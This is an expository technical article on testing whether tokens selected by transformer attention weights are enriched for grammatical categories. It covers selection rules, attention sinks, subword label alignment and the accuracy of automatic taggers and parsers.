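# Testing attention-selected tokens against part-of-speech, dependency and morphological annotations

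## What the comparison is and what it is meant to show

A language model processes text by repeatedly mixing information from different words, giving some more weight than others. Researchers call this weighting attention, and they often take the most heavily weighted words as the evidence behind the model's output. To check that these words are more than an arbitrary sample, researchers compare them with grammatical annotations. They test whether nouns, subjects or past-tense forms, for example, are more common among the heavily weighted words than in the text as a whole.

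The following sentence has two words marked:

> The **animal** didn't cross the **street** because it was too tired.

Uszkoreit (2017) used this example in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, to show how a translation model handles the pronoun "it". *The Illustrated Transformer*, an online tutorial, uses the same sentence. One part of the model attended most to the two marked words when it processed "it". The comparison is meant to show whether those two words differ grammatically from the rest.

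In this sentence they plainly do, since both are nouns and the sentence has no others. If "didn't" counts as two words, "did" and "n't", the sentence has twelve words, and two drawn at random would be the two nouns 1 time in 66. But Uszkoreit chose the sentence as an illustration, and the picture shows only one of eight parallel units at one stage of the model. The two nouns are also the only things "it" could refer to, and they are less common words than "the" or "was", so a preference for nouns, for possible referents or for uncommon words would have marked the same pair. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison over thousands of sentences, where these preferences mark different words.

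### Tokens, attention weights, heads and layers

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common word is usually one token, while a longer one may be split into several. *TPA* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements in model output, gives the example of "modification", which becomes "modi" and "fication". In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that BERT, an early transformer from Google, split about 8 per cent of the words in their data.

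At each token position the model holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers. An attention head is a unit that computes three further vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position *j* it has access to. The result is a score for each *j*. A function named softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

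$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and the division keeps the scores from growing as *d* increases. The attention weight α<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that position *i* gives to position *j*. The weights from each position add to 1.

Take the three tokens "The animal slept", and suppose that a head is updating the position of "slept" and arrives at scores of 0, 2 and 1:

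| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| animal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| slept | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The head's output is 0.09 times the value vector of "The", plus 0.67 times that of "animal", plus 0.24 times that of "slept".

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head always has to give weight to some token, and in many models a large part of the total lands on the first token, whatever that token is. A weight also does not measure an amount of information. If the value vector of "animal" were close to zero, the token would contribute almost nothing to the head's output despite its weight of 0.67. For this reason, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, multiply each weight by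 the size of what the head writes from that token.

A layer is one stage of the model. It runs many heads in parallel, processes their output further, and passes the resulting vectors to the next layer. The version of BERT that Clark and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025, has 61 layers of 128 heads, or 7,808. Each head computes its own weights, so "the attention a word receives" is never a single number. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, also has 144 heads, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the example sentence, with its full stop, were 13 tokens long, GPT-2 small would compute 91 weights per head and 13,104 in total. Any statement about the "most attended" words depends on the rule used to select a set of tokens from these weights.

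Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "animal" already contains information from other positions, so a high weight on that position in layer 9 applies to this combined information and not just to the word "animal".

### Three kinds of grammatical annotation

Most comparisons take their labels from Universal Dependencies, a community project that applies one inventory of grammatical categories to many languages. Its product is a collection of treebanks, which are sets of sentences with grammatical labels on every word. Zeman and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Dependencies 2.18*, released about 2.3 million annotated sentences in May 2026. Under the project's guidelines the example sentence carries these labels:

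| Word | Part of speech | Dependency relation | Morphological features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | det, to "animal" | Definite=Def, PronType=Art |
| **animal** | NOUN | nsubj, to "cross" | Number=Sing |
| did | AUX | aux, to "cross" | Mood=Ind, Number=Sing, Person=3, Tense=Past, VerbForm=Fin |
| n't | PART | advmod, to "cross" | Polarity=Neg |
| cross | VERB | root | VerbForm=Inf |
| the | DET | det, to "street" | Definite=Def, PronType=Art |
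| **street** | NOUN | obj, to "cross" | Number=Sing |
| because | SCONJ | mark, to "tired" | none |
| it | PRON | nsubj, to "tired" | Case=Nom, Gender=Neut, Number=Sing, Person=3, PronType=Prs |
| was | AUX | cop, to "tired" | Mood=Ind, Number=Sing, Person=3, Tense=Past, VerbForm=Fin |
| too | ADV | advmod, to "tired" | none |
| tired | ADJ | advcl, to "cross" | Degree=Pos |

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's class, such as DET for determiner, AUX for auxiliary verb or SCONJ for subordinating conjunction. Researchers often group the tags into content words, which carry most of the meaning, and function words, which mainly serve a grammatical role. *Integral Transformer* (2025), which proposes a modified attention mechanism, counts determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, auxiliaries and pronouns as function words. By this division, the example has five content words if adverbs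 are included ("animal", "cross", "street", "too" and "tired"), and both marked words are among them.

A dependency relation is a labelled link from a word to the word it depends on. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe et al., 2021) defines dependency as a binary, asymmetrical relation, so "animal" depends on "cross" and not the other way round. (Linguists call the word that another word depends on its head, which is unrelated to attention heads.) Dependency labels can distinguish words that share a part of speech. For example, "animal" and "street" are both singular nouns, but "animal" is the subject of "cross" (nsubj) and "street" is its object (obj). Part-of-speech tags alone would not show whether a model's attention heads favoured subjects over objects.

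Morphological features are the grammatical properties that a word form carries, such as past tense in "was" or singular number in "street". English marks few of them on nouns, while other languages mark more, as the parallel sentences on the Universal Dependencies site show. In "The dog was chased by the cat", the English nouns have the same form whatever their role. In the Czech version, "pes" (dog) is in the nominative case and "kočkou" (cat) is in the instrumental, so the word forms show who chased whom.

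These examples also show that the annotations overlap. Each determiner in the table has the tag DET and the relation det, and the nominative pronoun "it" is also a subject. A selection with too many determiners will also have too many det relations and definite articles. These three results describe the same pattern and are not independent evidence.

### Four claims of rising strength

Papers that report a grammatical pattern in attention can mean quite different things by it. The possible claims, from weakest to strongest, are:

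1. The selection is not random.
2. The selection follows grammar.
3. The selection follows grammar beyond what the position and frequency of words would produce.
4. The model used the selected tokens to arrive at this output.

The comparison tests the first two claims directly. A researcher counts the labels among the selected tokens and among all the available tokens, then works out how often a random draw would produce so large a gap. A gap that chance rarely produces is evidence both against randomness and for a link with grammar. Finding no gap is less informative. A rule that kept the first half of every document would not be random, but its mix of nouns and verbs might be much like that of the whole text.

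Researchers can also show that attention is non-random without using grammatical annotations. Maiorca and colleagues measured how much attention each token received in 67 models of very different sizes from different laboratories. After they removed the effect of position, each model's ranking of the tokens in a document correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. The correlation with the consensus for a different document was about 0.02. Attention in these models therefore clearly responds to the text. Grammatical annotations add a description of the words that attract it.

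It is harder to show that the pattern goes beyond position and frequency, because grammar is tied to both. English determiners come just before their nouns, and function words are the most common words in the language. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how much of each GPT-2 small head's attention connected words that are in a dependency relation. The head with the highest share, 42 per cent, attended to the previous token, and its attention varied less with the content of the text than any other head's. In their corpus a token has a 42 per cent chance of being in a dependency relation with its neighbour, so position alone accounts for the head's score. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports the same difficulty with heads that seemed to link verbs to their subjects.

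A control makes the claim testable, and the result differs between relations. Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with a rule that always guesses the word at a fixed distance. For the link between a determiner and its noun, the best head was right 94.3 per cent of the time and the rule 51.7 per cent. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "street light", the figures were 70.4 and 70.2 per cent, so the head's accuracy reflected little more than attention to the next word.

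Maiorca and colleagues applied a broader control. They tried to predict the attention that the models agreed on from five groups of word properties: grammatical role, surface form, frequency, predictability and position. Position predicted nothing, as expected, because they had already removed its effect from the attention they were predicting. Grammatical role was the best single group, and removing it from the full set caused one of the largest drops in how well the groups predicted attention. This supports a contribution from grammar that frequency does not explain. The contribution is limited, since all five groups together reached a correlation of 0.52 with the consensus, compared with 0.88 for a single model's own attention.

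The comparison does not test whether the model used the selected tokens. Its only inputs are the selection and the labels. It does not take the model's output into account or check whether removing a token changes that output. Tokens can attract weight and show a clear grammatical profile without affecting the output. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined Mistral-7B, an open model, and looked at commas, articles and line breaks 65 or more tokens back. These held about a sixth of the attention that remained once tokens that attract weight by default were excluded. They matched none of the operations that the study had identified, and the study concludes that the current position reads nothing from them. A selection by attention weight could pick up many of these tokens. A test would then correctly report an excess of articles and punctuation, but that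 excess would not be evidence that the model relied on them.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it reflects the model's underlying computation. A selection full of nouns and verbs looks like the words a person would underline, so a good grammatical match may make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

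### Where the practice came from

The comparison grew out of attention heatmaps, which are grids in which darker cells stand for larger weights. Vig and Belinkov trace these heatmaps to papers on translation, summarisation and textual inference from 2015 and 2016. Readers soon treated them as explanations. Uszkoreit wrote that seeing where the model attended "sheds some light on how the network made the decision".

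In 2019 researchers moved from single heatmaps to whole corpora. Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, labelled the words with an automatic tool, and added up the attention that each part of speech received. Nouns received 43 per cent of the attention in one head, compared with an average of 21 per cent across all heads. Clark and colleagues did similar work on BERT, using newspaper text that already had dependency labels. The assumption behind the heatmaps remained. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025), a study of machine translation, states explicitly that models, like people, focus on the parts of a sentence that they find important for a prediction, and then sums attention by part of speech.

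The question later became useful in two new areas. The first is highlighted explanations, which mark the input words that mattered most to an output. Sun lists attention weights among the ways of scoring those words, though researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains anything. The second is token selection in systems that handle very long texts, where attending to every token takes too much computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small scoring component that ranks all earlier tokens before attention begins. According to Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 and of the GLM-5 models attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, so selection is part of the model's computation and not only an analyst's summary of it.

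Other systems save memory by discarding stored tokens, and they differ in which kinds of token they keep. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) found, on a mathematics problem, that its method dropped punctuation and white space early, while particular heads kept pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. *Fast KVzip* (2026) used English books and code, and found that the heads that kept the fewest tokens kept mostly punctuation and line breaks. The two studies used different models, texts and methods, so neither refutes the other. A grammatical profile means little unless the reader knows which rule selected the tokens.

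## Turning attention weights into a set of selected tokens

Each attention head produces a grid of weights, but comparing them with grammatical labels requires a list of words. A selection rule turns the grid into a list by specifying which positions count as attending, which heads to include, whether to adjust the weights, and where to cut off the ranking. Any of these choices can change which words are selected, and therefore the share that are nouns.

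An invented head and a six-word sentence show how. Each row gives the attention from one word to itself and to the words before it:

| Attending word | The | dog | chased | a | small | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | | | | |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | | | | |
| chased | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | | |
| a | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| small | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
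| **Total received** | 3.50 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Suppose a researcher wants the two most attended words and leaves out "The", because first tokens attract attention whatever they are. Two reasonable rules select different words from the same weights. Using the last row selects "dog" and "cat", which are both nouns, while using the column totals selects "dog" and "chased", so only half the selected words are nouns.

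### Which positions count as attending

A model that generates text predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the last row is the natural choice for explaining a single prediction. In a classifier built on BERT, the equivalent is the row for the classification marker at the start of the text, because the classifier usually takes its input from that position.

Column totals suit the more general question of what a head attends to across a corpus. Vig and Belinkov used them for their part-of-speech figures on GPT-2 small. In such a model, a word receives attention only from itself and later positions, so the totals favour earlier words. "Dog" can receive attention from five positions and "cat" from one. Dividing each total by the number of positions that can attend to the word gives 0.21 for "dog", 0.20 for "cat" and 0.16 for "chased", so the two nouns again rank highest.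 Because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it, undivided totals also favour subjects over objects.

### Which heads and layers

The simplest way to handle many heads is to average their attention weights, but an average can hide a head that targets one word class. The GPT-2 small head that gave nouns 43 per cent of its attention, about twice the average, raises the mean share for nouns across all 144 heads by only about 0.15 percentage points.

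Averaging attention over heads also hides how a model divides attention among them. Maiorca and colleagues found agreement between models in attention summed over heads, but this division was much more specific to each model. When they computed it on two halves of their documents, the results correlated at 0.99 for the same model but at only 0.37 for models with different architectures. A grammatical profile of averaged attention may therefore reveal more about the text than about the particular model.

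A researcher who examines heads separately, picks the best one and reports its score on the same text will overstate its preference. For example, if all 144 heads really gave nouns 21 per cent of their attention, and the estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate would still be about 26 per cent on average. Choosing the head on one set of documents and measuring it on another avoids this bias.

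*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* followed this procedure with Mistral-7B, choosing 16 heads on one half of a set of novels and testing them on the other half, then swapping the halves. Thirteen heads were chosen both times. The test used the heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicted that the token after it would follow again. Adding this rule to a simple word-count forecaster raised its agreement with the model's own predictions by 1.56 and 1.60 percentage points in the two runs. Summing all 1,024 heads gave gains of 0.77 and 0.38 points. The sum partly hid information that the chosen heads carried, and the results on held-out novels show that the choice was not just luck.

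### Raw weights or weights times value norms

Value-norm weighting corrects for the small contribution of tokens with short value vectors. In the version that Maiorca and colleagues use, the score of token *j* in one head is

$$m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$$

where *n* is the number of positions, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the value vector of token *j*, and *W<sub>O</sub>* is the matrix that converts the head's result into its contribution to the model's main vector. The double bars denote length. If that length were 0.1 for "The" and 1 for every other word in the example, the last-row score of "The" would fall from 0.30 to 0.03. The top two words would then be "dog" and "cat" without any need to exclude the first token.

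Real heads can show this contrast. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. Selecting tokens by raw weight would therefore pick the marker at most positions, even though the head's output is smallest there.

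Weighting attention by value norms also brings the scores closer to a measure of influence. Maiorca and colleagues estimated how strongly small changes to each input token affected the output scores of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Across 85 documents, this sensitivity correlated at 0.635 with the weighted scores and at 0.534 with raw attention, which still leaves a wide gap between the weighted scores and sensitivity. Norms also ignore direction, so two heads that write opposite vectors both add to a token's score even though their contributions cancel.

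### How many tokens to keep

The remaining choice is how many of the top-ranked tokens to keep. A rule can keep the single strongest token, a fixed number *k*, a percentage of the text or every token above a threshold, or it can let *k* depend on the shape of the scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) lists the values used in earlier work on attribution methods: one or two tokens, five or ten tokens, 10 per cent of the input, or a quarter of the average input length.

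A fixed *k* selects a much larger share of a short text than of a long one. Sentences in Kamp and colleagues' data ranged from 6 to 73 tokens, so the top four tokens could be two-thirds of a sentence or about 5 per cent of it. Selecting a fixed percentage of tokens avoids this, but long documents then supply most of the selected tokens. A high *k* also weakens any grammatical pattern, because the label shares of a larger selection are closer to those of the whole text.

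Kamp and colleagues used a varying *k* that keeps local peaks. A token qualifies if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the text. Applied to the last row of the example, with end words compared to their one neighbour, the rules select:

| Rule | With "The" | Without "The" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest word | The (no nouns) | dog (all nouns) |
| Top three | The, dog, cat (two-thirds nouns) | dog, cat, chased (two-thirds nouns) |
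| Above the average weight | The, dog, cat (two-thirds nouns) | dog, cat, chased (two-thirds nouns) |
| Local peaks above the average | The, cat (half nouns) | dog, cat (all nouns) |

The peak rule drops "dog" when "The" is present because "The" is adjacent and has a higher weight. The rule never selects two adjacent words, so it tends to keep one word from a phrase such as "the small cat". That alone can change the proportions of determiners, adjectives and nouns among the selected tokens.

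When a model selects tokens itself, the unit of selection also matters. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a 109-billion-parameter model that selects 16 blocks of 128 consecutive tokens for each group of heads at each position. The total is 2,048 tokens, the same number that DeepSeek-V3.2 selects individually. But 128 consecutive tokens of ordinary prose contain most word classes in roughly their usual proportions, so the selected blocks would show little grammatical preference even if a few particular words had determined which blocks were selected.

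### First-token attention

In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57 per cent of attention went to the first token on average, and over 97 per cent in some heads. They called this "null attention" and excluded it. Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a lot of attention largely regardless of its meaning.

Larger and newer models behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80 per cent of attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, went to the opening marker. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received an average of 46.7 per cent of attention in a 15-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 83 per cent in one layer. The MiniMax model could leave out the block that contains the first token, but all the heads sampled from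 two of its layers still gave that token a substantial share of their attention.

The choice of layer matters because the share of attention that goes to sinks varies between layers. In Mistral-7B, sinks of all kinds received 60 per cent of attention overall, but 84 per cent in layer 2 and between 35 and 39 per cent in layers 0 and 13. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the effect becomes prominent only after layer 7.

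The usual explanation is that a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and putting it on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is useful because repeated mixing would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar. They replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker.

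The first position suits this role because every later position has access to it. It also has no earlier tokens to attend to, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the consequences in Llama and Qwen models:

1. A few entries in the first token's vector grow extremely large in an early layer.
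2. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, which makes all its other entries negligible.
3. The result is nearly the same vector whatever the token was, so its key is nearly constant too, and many heads have queries that match it.

When Sun and colleagues placed vocabulary items first, more than 98 per cent developed these extreme values, but few did in other positions. The weight on a first token is therefore almost no evidence about the word itself. Full stops and line breaks can also develop these values, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

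Some recent designs reduce the effect. Qiu and colleagues cut first-token attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent by adding a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that scales down a head's output when that output isn't useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Next uses such gates, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a learned term that absorbs spare attention. MiniMax tested a similar term in a smaller model and found that the first token remained the main sink in several heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 has gates but that its developers reported no sink measurements. Researchers therefore have to measure first-token attention in the model they are studying.

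### What exclusion does to the comparison

Excluding the first token can reverse a result. In the example, nouns make up 33 per cent of the words but receive 1.25 of the 6.00 units of attention, or 21 per cent, so the head seems to attend to nouns less than their frequency would predict. Without "The", nouns make up 40 per cent of the remaining words and receive 1.25 of the remaining 2.50 units, or 50 per cent, so the head seems to attend to them more than their frequency would predict. The first token has to be excluded from the word count too, because comparing 50 per cent with the original 33 per cent would exaggerate the difference.

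Excluding the first token also changes how much each attending position counts. Without the first column, the row for "dog" contributes only 0.20 to the totals and the row for "cat" contributes 0.70. Vig and Belinkov did not rescale the weights for their part-of-speech totals, so positions that attended mostly to the first token had little influence. Rescaling every row to add up to 1 would give positions equal influence, but it would magnify the few per cent of attention left in rows dominated by the sink. When they rescaled the weights to measure how widely attention was spread, they dropped positions that gave the first token more than 90 per cent of their attention.

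Researchers also have to decide whether to keep special markers and punctuation. Su and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that BERT's early heads often attend to the classification marker, its middle heads to a separator marker between text segments, and its deep heads to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. The markers have no part of speech, so keeping them would mean inventing a label. Removing them after selection could leave only one or two words in a top-four list, so it is cleaner to remove them before ranking.

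Punctuation does have a grammatical label, and excluding it can hide differences between attribution methods. Kamp and colleagues compared six such methods, none based on attention, on the same model. Punctuation made up roughly 10 per cent of the top four tokens for three of the methods but not for the others. They suggest that these three may find the approximate location of an important word rather than the exact token.

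Definitions of a sink vary as well. Su and colleagues describe a rule that flags tokens whose total attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. The attention weights from each position sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, the rule cannot flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

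Finally, excluding a sink from a grammatical comparison does not imply that the model ignores it. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the first token's vector holds global information that shapes the output. Even if that is right, the information belongs to the position rather than the word there, so excluding the token is still sensible.

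### Where the remaining attention goes in Mistral-7B

The Mistral-7B study offers a detailed breakdown of what remains after such exclusions. It covered all 1,024 heads and 102,400 attending positions, in passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Its exclusions were broad: the opening marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that took more than 5 per cent of the attention in its passage. The rest divided as follows:

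| Destination | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier match for the current context | 3.4% |
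| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Starts of sentences and paragraphs | 2.5% |
| Numbers and formatting | 3.2% |
| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |

Just over half of this attention falls into categories that depend only on distance, all within 64 tokens, so a selection based on it will contain many words that were simply nearby. Choosing individual heads only partly separates the categories, because in the median head the largest named category received 23 per cent of the non-sink attention.

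Among distant tokens, content words barely outweigh function words and punctuation. The study concluded that the current position reads nothing from distant function tokens, yet these tokens passed all the exclusion criteria. When the study applied its copying test to the 16 heads that gave them the most attention, the gains were only 0.14 and 0.06 points, smaller than for any control that ignored attention. The leading heads were in the first layer, but dropping that layer would not solve the problem because distant function tokens received at least 13 per cent of non-sink attention in every group of layers.

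## Attaching grammatical labels to model tokens

A selection rule selects model tokens, but grammatical labels belong to words. A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, mostly follows the frequency of character sequences and ignores grammar. It can split the noun "modification" into "modi" and "fication", neither of which is a noun. A token can also span two grammatical words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "didn't" into "didn" and "'t", while Universal Dependencies splits it into "did" and "n't", so the first token contains an auxiliary and one letter of a particle.

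### Three ways to label a split word

Suppose that the last word of "They saw the modification fail" gives these attention weights:

| They | saw | the | modi | fication | fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the first token, the strongest token is "the", a determiner.

Clark and colleagues convert tokens to words before making any comparisons. They add up the attention that the pieces of a word receive, which gives "modification" 0.35 and makes a noun the most attended word. They average the attention that the pieces give. If "modi" gives 0.20 to "saw" and "fication" gives 0.10, then "modification" gives "saw" 0.15. Averaging keeps each word's outgoing weights at a total of 1, whereas adding would bring the total for "modification" to 2 and count it twice as an attending word.

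Vig and Belinkov keep the tokens and copy the word's label to every piece, so "modi" and "fication" are both labeled as nouns. For this one attending word, nouns receive 0.35 under their measure, the same as with adding. But "modification" occupies two attending positions, and a count of selected tokens could include it twice.

A third method assigns tags by character. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used it in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* to give part-of-speech tags to the tokens of Pythia, a family of open models. They tagged whole words, passed each tag to the word's characters, and gave each token the tag that most of its characters carried. "Modi" and "fication" again become nouns. The method is more useful for "didn", which becomes an auxiliary because three of its four letters belong to "did", while "'t" becomes a particle. Fehlauer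 and colleagues discarded tokens that had no majority tag or an unknown one. A researcher comparing selected tokens with others would have to discard such tokens from both sets.

### Why words that split often are over-counted

Copying a word's label to each of its tokens inflates the share of any class whose words often split. For example, if 50 words in a 1,000-word text are names that split into three tokens each, and no other word splits, names make up 5 per cent of the words but 13.6 per cent of the tokens (150 of 1,100). A random selection of tokens would then contain about 13.6 per cent names, which would look like a 2.7-fold enrichment if compared with their share of words.

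Counting both sets in tokens removes this error, but three selected pieces of one name still count as three observations. The same happens with long inflected forms in languages such as Finnish or Turkish. Copying a word's labels to its tokens also attaches a feature such as plural number to every piece, including a stem that doesn't contain the plural ending.

Analysing whole words counts each name once but still favours words split into more pieces. If a random rule keeps 10 per cent of tokens, a one-piece word has a 10 per cent chance of selection, while a three-piece name has a 27 per cent chance that at least one piece is selected. Summing the weights of a word's pieces also favours words with more pieces. In the example, "Modification" has a higher total than "the" (0.35 to 0.25), but its average per piece is only 0.175. A researcher can rank words by both the sum and the average, or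 compare only words with the same number of pieces. If names stand out only under the sum, their length is the more likely explanation.

### Treebanks and automatic taggers

The labels come either from people, as in the treebank that Clark and colleagues used, or from software such as spaCy, which Vig and Belinkov used. Hand-annotated treebanks have fewer errors and exist for many languages. Release 2.15 of Universal Dependencies has 296 treebanks for 168 languages, according to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a test of grammatical knowledge in language models. But the texts in treebanks may not resemble the ones a researcher wants to explain, and annotation quality varies. For well-resourced languages, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* leaves out very small treebanks because they may add inconsistent annotation.

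Automatic tools can label any text. Besides spaCy, the common choices are Stanza, from Stanford University, and UDPipe, from Charles University in Prague. Their developers usually report three percentages: words with the correct part of speech, words with all morphological features correct, and words with both the correct dependency relation and the correct word to depend on. The last is the labelled attachment score, or LAS. Stanford NLP's *Model Performance* and ÚFAL's *UDPipe 2 Models* give the scores for the two tools. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, reached higher ones by training a general language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, to write out the analysis:

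| Tool and test text | Part of speech | All features | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza, English web text | 96.2 | 96.4 | 86.8 |
| UDPipe 2, English web text | 96.6 | 97.1 | 89.1 |
| UDPipe 2, same text with correct word boundaries | 97.5 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B after training, same text with correct word boundaries | 98.6 | not tested | 94.1 |
| UDPipe 2, German | 96.7 | 91.2 | 83.5 |
| Stanza, average over treebanks | 94.7 | 91.7 | 79.0 |

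The Stanza and UDPipe figures come from different treebank releases, so small differences between them mean little. Matsuda and colleagues suspect that their models' original training included the part-of-speech tags.

Part-of-speech labels are therefore the most reliable for these comparisons, and dependency labels the least. LAS somewhat understates the reliability of dependency labels for a study that only counts relations, because it counts a correct label as an error when the word is linked to the wrong head. For Arabic text with correct word boundaries, *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) reports an LAS of 89.3 for the best parser, although 94.6 per cent of that parser's relation labels were correct.

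Finding word boundaries is a large source of error in some languages. Written Hebrew attaches prepositions and conjunctions to the next word, and a tool has to separate them before it can label them. UDPipe's labelled attachment score (LAS) on one Hebrew treebank is 90.0 with correct boundaries and 68.1 from raw text. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, UDPipe's part-of-speech accuracy drops from 95.8 to 86.9 per cent.

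Some apparent errors are disagreements about the annotation scheme. The Arabic plural for "students" is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in function. Adel and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash often gave the functional answer, which counted as wrong because the reference labels follow form. Even so, a specialised tagger got all 14 features right for 96.3 per cent of words, against 86.6 per cent for Gemini with ten similar examples in each prompt. Gemini was also at least 1,000 times slower.

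A model can score well overall but poorly on some categories. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, found an accuracy of about 97 per cent on Late Modern English tags. The score fell to about 87 when every tag counted equally, because the models did poorly on rare tags. An enrichment test on a rare tag should therefore use the accuracy for that tag rather than the overall score.

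### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

The scores in the table are for text similar to the tools' training data. *GENTLE* (Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues, 2023) took a tagger trained on 12 common English genres and tested it on eight unusual ones. Accuracy on detailed tags fell from 97.5 to 88.3 per cent. It was 95.9 per cent on esports commentary, where 8 per cent of tokens were absent from the reference corpus, and 75.2 per cent on course syllabuses, where 24 per cent were absent. Part of the drop is due to the difficulty of the material, since human annotators agreed with each other on only about 95 per cent of tags and had an LAS of 84.7.

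Dependency labels lose more accuracy. In *CAIT*, Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an LAS of 85.2 for Stanza as distributed on conversations between children and adults, and 92.5 for a parser trained on such speech. Stanza often labelled a name used to address someone as an object or as the root of the sentence. These errors would look like real grammatical patterns in a study of subjects and objects in dialogue. The most extreme case is Katharevousa, a formal variety of Greek. Stanza scores 88.9 on one modern Greek treebank, but *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026) reports 34.0 for Stanza's pretrained Greek model.

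Training on varied text improves tagging and parsing. According to *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026), adding more genres to UDPipe's Czech training data cut tagging errors by 24 per cent and parsing errors by 18 per cent, mostly on text unlike the original data. Newer versions of a tool can be less accurate, however. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) tested the current Stanza release on medieval Latin and found that four of its five Latin packages had lost part-of-speech accuracy, one by 11 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report the tool's version and package as well as its name.

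### Choosing the tag set

Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags. The older Penn Treebank set for English has more, with separate tags for singular and plural nouns and for several verb forms, but it merges some categories that Universal Dependencies distinguishes. Its tag IN covers both prepositions such as "in" and subordinating conjunctions such as "because". It also tags "did" and "was" as past-tense verbs, whereas Universal Dependencies has its own tag for auxiliaries.

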